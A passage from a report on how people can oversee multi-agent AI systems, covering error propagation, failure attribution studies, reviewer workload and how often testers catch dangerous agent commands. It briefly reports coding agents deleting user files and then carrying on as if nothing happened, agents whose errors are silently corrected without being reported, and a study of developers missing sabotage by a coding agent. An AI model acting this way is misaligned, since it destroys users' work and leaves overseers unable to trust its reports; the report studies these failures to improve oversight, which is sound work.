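*Minimal Oversight* uses a model in which mistakes are harder to contain, because an agent's chance of being right is its own skill multiplied by the quality of what it receives. If the plan, the brief and the action are each right 90% of the time when their inputs are good, the final result is right 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A perfect review of the plan would raise this to 81%. The other 19% of results would still be wrong because of errors in the brief or the action.

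Reviews can also hide how good the agents are. In the paper's example, an agent is right 66.7% of the time and a corrector catches 70% of its errors:

delivered quality = 0.667 + (0.333 × 0.70) = 0.90

Someone who sees only the corrected work sees 90%, so the agent looks 1.35 times as good as it is. The paper calls this masking. If lead agents often write bad briefs and the orchestrator repairs them without reporting it, the engineer may conclude that the lead agents are reliable and give them more freedom. In the paper's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected quality granted agents 36% too much authority. The paper proposes recording quality both before and after correction at each handoff.

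The paper also argues for correcting upstream first, because better work near the start of a chain gives every later agent better inputs. When one agent's output goes to several others, a single correction protects all of them. The argument is strongest when several branches draw on the same source and later merge, because their errors then tend to coincide. In the simulations, sharing a source barely changed average quality, but quality at the merge dropped by 29% when that source failed.

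In one reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, a generator writes code, a reviewer inspects it, three checks run in parallel, and a final gate decides what to merge. The reviewer's stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. Because all three checks depend on that stage, the paper recommends improving the reviewer or simplifying the branches before putting more effort into the final gate.

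However, the model's formulas do not always favor checking the top layer. In the three-layer example, a corrector that catches 70% of errors raises final quality to 78.6% if it checks the plan, but to 91.9% if it checks the finished actions. The last corrector does better because, in the model, it catches inherited mistakes as easily as new ones. In the migration, it would have to check 1,200 actions instead of one plan, and it might not recognize inherited mistakes such as the order to delete inactive customers.

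Upstream correction therefore makes most sense where many agents depend on one source, or where later reviewers can't see what the user asked for. The evidence for it comes from simulations that share the theory's assumptions, including that agents fail independently and that correctors catch errors at a constant rate. Nobody has yet tested the advice in a working company.

### How errors spread under different structures

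A check can also happen on the way up, when a central agent examines the workers' results before combining them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n workers that each make an error with probability p, where a single surviving error spoils the result. If the central agent catches a share d of the errors, these assumptions give:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^n

If 40 workers each have an error rate of 1% and nobody checks their work, the system has a 33.1% chance of failure. A central agent that catches three-quarters of the errors lowers this to 9.5%, which is still more than nine times the chance that a single worker fails.

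Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how structure affects real agents by testing 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In the centralized structure, an orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work. In the decentralized structure, agents talk to one another as equals. The hybrid structure combines these two. In the independent structure, agents work alone, and a program then joins their answers without comparing them.

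| Structure | Error amplification in the logs | Extra computation | Change on financial analysis | Change on game planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 4.4 | 285% | +80.8% | −50.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% | +73.1% | −39.1% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 263% | +74.5% | −41.5% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% | +57% | −70.0% |

The last three columns compare each structure with a single agent.

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents generated. It does not mean that independent agents produced 17 times as many wrong answers. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. For instance, independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often. The amplification factor also did not significantly predict success once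 the researchers accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, but these figures can't confirm the theorem, which is about the chance of failure.

The results for the centralized structure show that the top layer can help or do damage. Financial analysis splits naturally into parts, such as company filings and news, that agents can study separately. The game-planning tasks mostly don't. To craft one object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. The centralized system assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. The fault was in the division of labor rather than the workers' actions, and a person reading the plan might have noticed it.

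### Where failures begin

Researchers have gone through failed runs and recorded which agent was responsible, to find out how much a plan review could prevent. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined 184 failures from 127 systems for decisive errors, meaning mistakes whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run had several, they counted the earliest.

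One of the systems studied was Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, open files and do other jobs. The web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than the orchestrator. Because the orchestrator acts first, counting the earliest error should bias the results toward blaming it, so the web-browsing agent's higher count is fairly good evidence that serious mistakes also start at lower layers.

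Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that that dataset recorded what the agents produced but not the instructions and context they received. Without this information, developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of cases. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong company may have misread its instructions or followed bad ones, and a reviewer needs to see the instructions to tell which.

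Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems, along with their inputs. More than half of the failures originated in agents that act on outside systems, such as websites or files, and 18–29% in orchestrators and planners. In the hand-built systems, though, failures were concentrated in the early planning steps. The start of a run may therefore deserve attention even if the orchestrator accounts for a minority of failures.

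Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, reached the opposite conclusion. They analyzed failures in four systems, for research, coding, web browsing and document search, and attributed only 32.4% to the agents that carried out the tasks. Those agents accounted for no more than 36.2% of failures in any one system. Most of the other failures came from the orchestrator.

| Study | Material | Which error counts | Result by layer |
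|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures, 127 systems | The earliest one whose correction would have saved the run | In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent made the most |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 failures, 3 systems | The point where the run could no longer recover | Over 50% at agents acting on outside systems, 18–29% at orchestrators and planners |
| Zhu and colleagues | Failures in 4 systems | The responsible agent | 32.4% at the agents doing the tasks, most of the rest at the orchestrator |

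The orchestrator's share is not the same as the plan's share. Zhu and colleagues argue that orchestrators fail because they lose focus as the agents' results pile up. They model an orchestrator's uncertainty about which agent to use next, at time t in the run, as:

uncertainty = A × e^(−γt) × sin(ωt + φ) + β × ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term swings up and down and fades as the orchestrator works out how to do the task. The second grows as the context gets longer, and H₀ is a constant. Zhu and colleagues report that the equation fits the runs they measured, on 679 tasks of up to 20 steps each. If they are right about the cause, many of the orchestrator's mistakes happen well into a run. An engineer who approved the migration plan at nine o'clock would not have seen a decision the orchestrator made at ten, after reading hundreds of reports.

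### How the rules for blame change the count

The studies disagree partly because they assign blame differently. Suppose a lead agent writes a faulty brief for deleting inactive customers, an automated reviewer approves it, and a worker carries it out. Zhang and colleagues would blame the lead agent, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the run could still recover until the reviewer missed the error. A company using Chen and colleagues' rule could add reviewers and see the lead agents' share of failures fall, even if the lead agents kept writing the same bad briefs.

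Loops are another difficult case. If a copy command keeps failing, the problem may be the orchestrator's instructions or the way the worker carries them out. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes the failure to the orchestrator if it repeats essentially the same instruction despite the error messages, and to the worker if the orchestrator suggests sensible changes and the worker still fails.

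*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against choosing a single cause for a failure, because people can reasonably explain the same failure in different ways. When the inactive customers were deleted, for example, a clearer instruction from the orchestrator, a better brief or a worker without permission to delete would each have saved the records. Since reviews at different layers could each prevent the same failure, the percentages of failures preventable at each layer may add up to more than 100%.

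Tracing a failure to its cause is also slow. Zhang and colleagues needed three experts and about 84 hours to label 184 failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Software is not yet a good substitute. The best automatic methods in that study identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. With complete logs, Chen and colleagues raised these figures to 65.9% and 30.3%. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that models used as judges give conflicting explanations of what went wrong.

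The 2025 study's results may also be out of date, because many of its agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models can carry out much longer tasks, so a smaller share of failures may now come from poor execution. A company would need to examine its own system's failures to know whether this is true there.

### Good plans that still fail

A more direct test is to give agents a good plan and see how they perform. Aghzal, Stein and Yao did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours and saving it as the user's home store. Experts had marked the essential steps of each task. A model turned them into a readable plan, which the researchers checked and corrected.

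With these plans, agents succeeded on 36.4% of tasks using GPT-5-nano, 29.2% using Claude Haiku 4.5, and 17.3% using Gemini 2.5 Flash. A careful reviewer would have had good reason to approve the plans, but most of the tasks failed with all three models.

The plans had only about three subgoals each, but the GPT-5-nano agent had trouble turning them into clicks and searches. Of its actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open a web address directly, the page didn't exist 32.0% of the time. It completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans, which implies a success rate of about 73% per subgoal if subgoals succeed or fail independently.

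These were small, inexpensive models, and another model judged whether they had succeeded, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's best agents fail. But even rare failures matter in large jobs. If workers completed each of the migration's 24 briefs correctly 99% of the time, there would be a 21% chance that at least one brief went wrong, however good the plan was.

Aghzal and colleagues also let the agents revise their plans once after running into trouble. Success improved substantially, although the new plans resembled the human ones less. Among plans written in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. The agents had learned something about the websites that they could not have known when they wrote the first plan. Some flaws in a plan therefore can't be found until a lower layer tries to carry it out. For example, a migration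 plan might look sound until a worker finds that half the old phone numbers are in a free-text notes field. A review of the plan can catch this only if the worker reports the problem and the company reviews the plan again.

### Checking the parts and checking the whole

Reviewing each layer separately would also leave gaps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can come from interactions between components that all work as designed, so checks on the components can't replace a check on the whole system. Suppose one worker converts country names to codes while another selects French customers by looking for "France". Each command would pass a review on its own, but if the conversion runs first, the second worker finds no French customers.

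Later agents may not notice that something is missing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the system still gave a confident answer. In another case in the same experiment, agents criticized one another's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. Adding reviewers can therefore remove a right answer as well as a wrong one, especially if the reviewers pressure one another to agree.

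The reviewer also needs to check the work against the right standard. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from 1,642 runs of seven agent frameworks into 14 types, grouped under poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. The types don't identify the layer where a failure began, so they don't show how many failures began in the plan. ChatDev, one of the systems studied, writes software with a team of agents, and its low-level checks of the finished code missed some failures. Its success rate rose by 15.6% when the researchers added a check against the task's overall goal.

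For the migration, this suggests testing each command and also comparing the finished work with what the head of data requested. One such check is to count the French customers in both databases.

### What share of failures a plan review could stop

The studies allow a rough estimate of how far approving the plan protects the rest of the work:

share of failures stopped = share that begin in the plan × chance that the reviewer catches them

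If 18–29% of failures begin in the plan, as Chen and colleagues' figures for orchestrators and planners suggest, a reviewer who catches half of all bad plans would stop about 9–15% of failures. Zhu and colleagues attributed 32.4% of failures to the agents doing the tasks. If all the other failures began in the plan, the same reviewer would stop about 34% of failures, and a perfect reviewer would still miss the 32.4%. Both reviewers would probably stop fewer failures than these estimates suggest, because orchestrators also make mistakes after a person has approved the plan.

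Counting failures understates the importance of the plan in another way, because these studies count a failed task once whether the mistake affected one step or the whole run. In the migration, a bad plan could spoil 1,200 actions, while a mangled accent spoils one customer's address. So the plan could rank first in value per minute of review and still account for a minority of failures. Failure counts also understate the importance of a rare deletion that nobody can undo.

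A company could collect better figures for its own system by recording, for each incident, what the damage cost and every layer at which someone could have stopped it. As with planted errors, a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If a plan review could have stopped 10 of the first 30 incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%.

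## How much agent work a person can review, and how well

Reviewing the plan leaves a large share of failures to be caught in the layers below, so a company that wants people to check those layers has to work out how many reviewers it needs. That number is easy to underestimate, because a reviewer who has just enough time on average can still fall far behind. Even reviewers who have time to look at a request may not notice what is wrong with it.

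### The reviewers the migration would need

In an hour, the migration's agents produce one plan, 24 briefs and 1,200 actions. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for the plan, 3 minutes for each brief and 20 seconds for each action, a full review takes:

(1 × 10) + (24 × 3) + (1,200 × 1/3) = 482 minutes

The review takes 482 minutes of work an hour, and eight people working without a pause have only 480, so the company would need at least nine. Shorter plans and briefs would barely change this, because reviewing the actions takes 400 of the 482 minutes.

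One engineer could instead review only the plan and the irreversible actions, and leave the rest to automated reviewers. If 2% of the actions are irreversible, the engineer gets 24 of them an hour, which take 48 minutes to review at 2 minutes each. Reviewing the plan brings the total to 58 minutes. The engineer would then be busy 97% of the time, and because requests don't arrive at even intervals, some would have to wait.

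Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of how long a request waits before the engineer gets to it:

average wait = average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The 25 reviews take an average of 2.32 minutes each, so the average wait is about 67 minutes. If only 1% of the actions are irreversible, the engineer has 34 minutes of work and the average wait is about 3.4 minutes. Raising the share of irreversible actions from 1% to 2% increases the work by 70% and makes the wait 20 times as long.

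| Irreversible actions | Work per hour | Busy share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.5%) | 22 minutes | 37% | 1.8 minutes |
| 12 (1%) | 34 minutes | 57% | 3.4 minutes |
| 18 (1.5%) | 46 minutes | 77% | 8 minutes |
| 24 (2%) | 58 minutes | 97% | 67 minutes |

Waits grow so sharply because the engineer has less and less spare time to catch up. After a ten-minute phone call, an engineer with 34 minutes of work an hour has the other 26 minutes free and clears the backlog in about 23 minutes. With 58 minutes of work, only two minutes an hour are free, and catching up takes five hours. A burst of requests has the same effect as the phone call, and the engineer can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for the next busy one. One more irreversible action per hour would bring the work to 60 minutes an hour, and in the model the queue would then grow without limit.

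The 67-minute figure depends on the model's assumptions that requests arrive at random and that review times vary a lot. If review always took exactly 10 minutes for the plan and exactly 2 for each action, the average wait would be 49 minutes. Both figures are long-run averages, so waits would be shorter for many hours after an engineer starts the morning with an empty queue.

The model also assumes that the agents keep sending requests at the same rate however long they wait. With an average wait of 67 minutes, about 28 requests would be in the queue at any time. If each one held up a worker, 28 of the 40 workers would be idle. The workers as a group would then send fewer requests, which would shorten the queue but slow the migration.

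A second engineer sharing the same queue would cut the average wait from 67 minutes to about 42 seconds. Each engineer would be busy less than half the time, and this idle time, which a manager might see as waste, keeps the waits short.

### How fast people read and agents write

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so a reviewer with 20 seconds to judge an action can read about 80 words. That is enough for a short command and a line of explanation, but not for the brief behind the command. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 33.2 seconds when they saw the arranged facts about a request. At that pace, a full review of the migration would need more than 12 people.

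Models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. By Long and colleagues' conversion, a person reads ordinary prose at about 5.3 tokens a second, while the coding agents measured in *TraceLab* (2026) wrote 33.9 to 46.8, six to nine times as fast. Code is probably slower to read. By the much rougher figures in a developer's blog that Long and colleagues cite, agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute and focused readers read 20 to 40.

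Agents don't write all the time, though. In the sessions that *TraceLab* analyzed, agents spent 92.3% of the time waiting for a person. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, and the median stretch of writing was 5.7 seconds. One wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes, so some of those people had left their desks. While agents were working on a request, they spent about 41% of the time writing and most of the rest running tools. At that rate, a worker that never waited for a person would write about three times as fast as a person reads, and keeping up with 40 such workers would take more than 100 people reading nonstop. A reviewer could skip some of this text, such as the agents' intermediate reasoning.

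A single instruction to Claude Code can lead to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, according to figures from Anthropic that Long and colleagues cite. Reading that output takes more than 13 minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that the agent does more work per instruction for people who know the subject better. The people best qualified to review the work may therefore have the most to read.

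People who watch text appear still need to read it afterwards. Participants in *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people follow code as it appears on a screen, said very fast output was impossible to read in real time. Some waited for it to finish before reading, and one said that trying to keep up meant not actually processing the code.

Large teams of agents widen the gap between how much code agents write and how much a person can review. Cursor's hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week, or roughly 6,000 lines an hour. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, one person would need 10 to 21 working weeks just to read the code.

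### How many agents one person can oversee

In management, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents, asking how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. They don't propose a number, because the span depends on the task. Critical work may justify close, expensive supervision of a few agents, while routine work allows a wider span with less detailed checks.

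Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar quantity, called fan-out. It estimates how many robots of the same kind one operator can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. A robot that needs one minute of attention after every four minutes alone has a fan-out of five.

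Measured fan-out is often small. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 in a search-and-rescue task, rising to 2.30 when the robots could plan. Fan-out is the inverse of the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up (*Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, 2020), so planning cut that share from about 60% to 43%. In the simulated-robot experiments described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots tailed off after about eight, though the researchers thought this number depended heavily on the task.

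Larger fleets also make it harder to know what is going on. According to *FleetScape* (2026), drone operators have to keep switching between individual drones and the mission's goals, which can add to their workload and weaken their grasp of the situation. Operators can manage more robots if each one needs less help, or if one command directs several of them. An agent hierarchy uses both methods, since the orchestrator turns one request into work for 40 agents. The low numbers from robotics are therefore not an upper limit on how many agents a person can supervise.

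The formula's result for the migration depends heavily on what the engineer reviews. If the engineer reads every action, each worker takes up 10 minutes of the engineer's time per hour, and the fan-out is six. If the engineer reads only irreversible actions, which are 2% of the total, each worker takes up 1.2 minutes and the fan-out is 50. That is more than the migration's 40 workers, but the formula leaves out the time the engineer spends on the plan. It also treats an operator who is never idle as the ideal, although the queue would become very long well before that point.

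Neglect time is also hard to measure when a failing agent looks like a successful one. An operator can see on a map that a drone has drifted off course, but a worker that leaves out the customers listed under "France" still reports that it has finished. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a similar problem in an underground robot competition. One team had designed its robots to need very little help from the one human supervisor the rules allowed. At the team's first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong types and locations for the objects they found, so the team gave the supervisor more ways to step in.

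Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding-agent sessions at once. Most commonly, they ran three. The most they had tried was typically between three and eight, although one developer had given small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers then built a dashboard that helps developers plan the work and see which agents need attention, and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, participants ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest, compared with 2.31 without it, and finished an average of 5.69 of six tasks, compared with 4.19.

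Participants' sense of control and self-reported success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly. One participant became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. The study shows that a good display helps people keep more agents busy, but it didn't require anyone to review code, so whether people can also check more work is still unknown.

### What 1,053 testers caught

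The experiment in which auto mode far outperformed paid testers also shows how well people review agents' actions. Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it was harmless.

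The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The table shows how often the two agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers and the classifier together would hardly have been better than using the classifier alone. If a refusal by either were enough to stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

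They also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the migration, an engineer with 24 irreversible actions to review each hour would reach 50 in a little over two hours. If nine people shared all 1,200 actions, each would reach 50 in under half an hour. The earlier estimate of what a minute of review is worth was based on the engineer catching 40% of bad irreversible actions. If the engineer caught 5%, reviewing irreversible actions would be worth less per minute than reviewing briefs.

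A test environment suits this comparison because the people and the classifier could judge the same commands without causing any harm. The test shows that people approve commands they could be expected to recognize as dangerous, but not how often an engineer would do so on a live customer database. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have correctly assumed that nothing in the test could do real damage. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and the dangerous commands were easier to spot than a subtle mistake would be.

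The drop after 50 prompts looks like fatigue, but part of it may occur because the testers who reach 50 are the ones who click through prompts quickly. Anthropic also makes the classifier that did so well, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Other evidence suggests that the low detection rate is not limited to Anthropic's test. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, but half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe. Reviewing real agents is more like Anthropic's test, in which one dangerous command appeared in a long run of ordinary ones.

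In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people review them carelessly.

### When nobody looks at the request

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In many of these cases nobody had looked at what the agent was doing, whereas Anthropic's testers had seen the dangerous command. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm by the agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

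Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. A few reports had both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, which the user could not learn by reading the prompt more slowly.

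Users commonly turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

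The damage was permanent in 40% of the cases whose outcome is known, and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but too late to prevent it. Of the agents whose reaction is known, 68% carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These counts don't measure how often review works, because people publish reports when an agent wipes their files but rarely when they stop it in time. The collection also can't show that approving everything is riskier than reviewing each prompt, because nobody knows how many users do each without an accident. The user was often not the only cause. Zhong and colleagues found faults in the model in 168 reports and in the software that runs its commands in 218.

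To interrupt people less and show them more at each review, the researchers built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed the combined result. It requires approval beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. With this design, the engineer in the migration would see a list of changed and deleted files instead of a series of commands. The system was built for files, so the company would need something similar for its databases.

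### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

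Human review did not keep up as the company's total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a review with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

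The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that careful review hardly increased with demand. Reviewers who had twice the work and no more time for it probably read less closely, although a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without commenting.

The delays also resemble those in the queue model. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays fell across the company as a whole, but He and colleagues attribute this to work bypassing human review rather than to faster reviewing.

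Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. So the company could drop human review from many changes without a visible collapse in quality. The dropped reviews may not have caught many problems, especially if they were silent approvals of code that an automated reviewer had already checked. This supports removing human review from routine, reversible work.

But reverts are a crude measure of what reviewers miss, because a developer can repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They found that authors who had just merged AI-written code were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. Counting reverts also leaves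 out undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to change later. The biggest difference for the migration is that a deleted customer record may be impossible to recover, whereas developers can undo a bad merge.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate where the researchers could detect AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. AI-written code may need fewer comments per line, but the estimate is consistent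 with the software company's steady three reviews a month.

Many developers now use AI to help review code as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% of 2,590 developers had done so, and interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests may have led them to. Checking the AI's comments takes time, though. At OpenAI, where a model reviews every internal pull request, Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes comments that looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. Trębacz also saw people start to treat the model's approval as proof that code was safe.

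Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people understood the work, which counts of reviews or comments can't show. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. In the migration, an auditor might ask the engineer why a particular deletion was safe to approve. If a quarter of all work would fail such a test, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. The audits would take up expert time that is already scarce, with meetings of perhaps 90 minutes each, and no AI company has tried them yet.

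## Whether people catch more in plans or in single actions

No published experiment appears to have put the same fault in a plan and in an action and compared how often people noticed it. Users engage more with plans, but that doesn't mean they catch more mistakes in them. So even if reviewers miss most dangerous commands, having them review plans instead may not help.

### What rejection rates measure

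Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. The gap is good evidence that users pay attention to plans, since people who clicked through every plan without reading would not reject so many. It's weaker evidence that they find errors, because a user can reject a sound plan out of preference. In the migration, for example, the head of data might send back a good plan because the French office wants its records moved first.

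A plan also gives the user more to object to. Suppose it contains 16 separate choices, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a single permission request. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.03)^16 = 39%

Users could therefore reject 39% of plans even if they examined each choice no more closely than a command. This is only an illustration, since real plans vary in length.

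People also have to reject the right plans. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would stop the same share of good plans as bad ones. Anthropic has a rough check on this for commands, where its paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous ones, more than four times the everyday rejection rate. It reports no similar test for plans.

### An early experiment with plans and steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied both kinds of review in one experiment. Its results come from 248 people, recruited online, who used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and planning a trip. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulated environment, wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

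One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A second could supervise execution by approving each action, giving feedback on it or choosing a different one. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

| What participants controlled | Average plan quality (1–5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% |
| Execution only | 3.8 | 53% |
| Plan only | 3.6 | 47% |
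| Both | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results could be due to chance. But editing lowered the quality of plans overall, mainly because participants made good ones worse. The three correct plans started with the top score of 5 and ended with averages between 4.3 and 4.8.

Editing helped with one task, in which the user wanted two currency transactions and the plan put both in a single step. The assistant took only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction when nobody edited the plan. When participants could edit it, only 10–13% got a correct result, so most did not fix the problem.

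Supervising execution clearly helped with a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the user's request. It succeeded 3–6% of the time without supervision and 22–23% with it. He et al. conclude that involving people in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning, although both took more effort and lowered participants' confidence.

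Participants were poor at telling good plans from bad ones. The researchers asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. On average across the published results, participants who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones. Neither editing nor supervising made participants' trust more accurate overall. He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked right because their structure was clear and logical.

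This test may have been too harsh on participants, because a plan's quality did not always predict the result. With no human involvement, the flawed credit card plan produced a correct result 78% of the time, while the correct plan for Japan did so only 6% of the time. The study still counted people as wrong for trusting the credit card plan and right for trusting the Japan plan.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. People may still find plausible plans hard to judge, since better models can also write more convincing ones. Later experiments have not settled whether people catch more in plans or in single actions. Ghosh and colleagues varied the questions people answered about a plan, and Zhou and colleagues varied when people checked an agent's steps, but neither group compared reviewing plans with reviewing actions.

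### Rules written before the agent acts

People who approve a plan decide before they know the exact actions. Writing rules in advance has the same drawback, although a rule covers a category of actions instead of one job. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared such rules with decisions made during the work.

In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, for example by buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

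The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and sent the participant the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
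|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Agents completed 94.1% of the necessary actions under individual approval and 96.9% under automated review. Yan reports that completion was also high with written rules. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the time they saved compared with approving every action could be due to chance.

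The rules blocked the least overreach because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decisions to the participants themselves. The "ask" rules sent 199 cases of overreach back to them, and they approved 133. Only 15 cases ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

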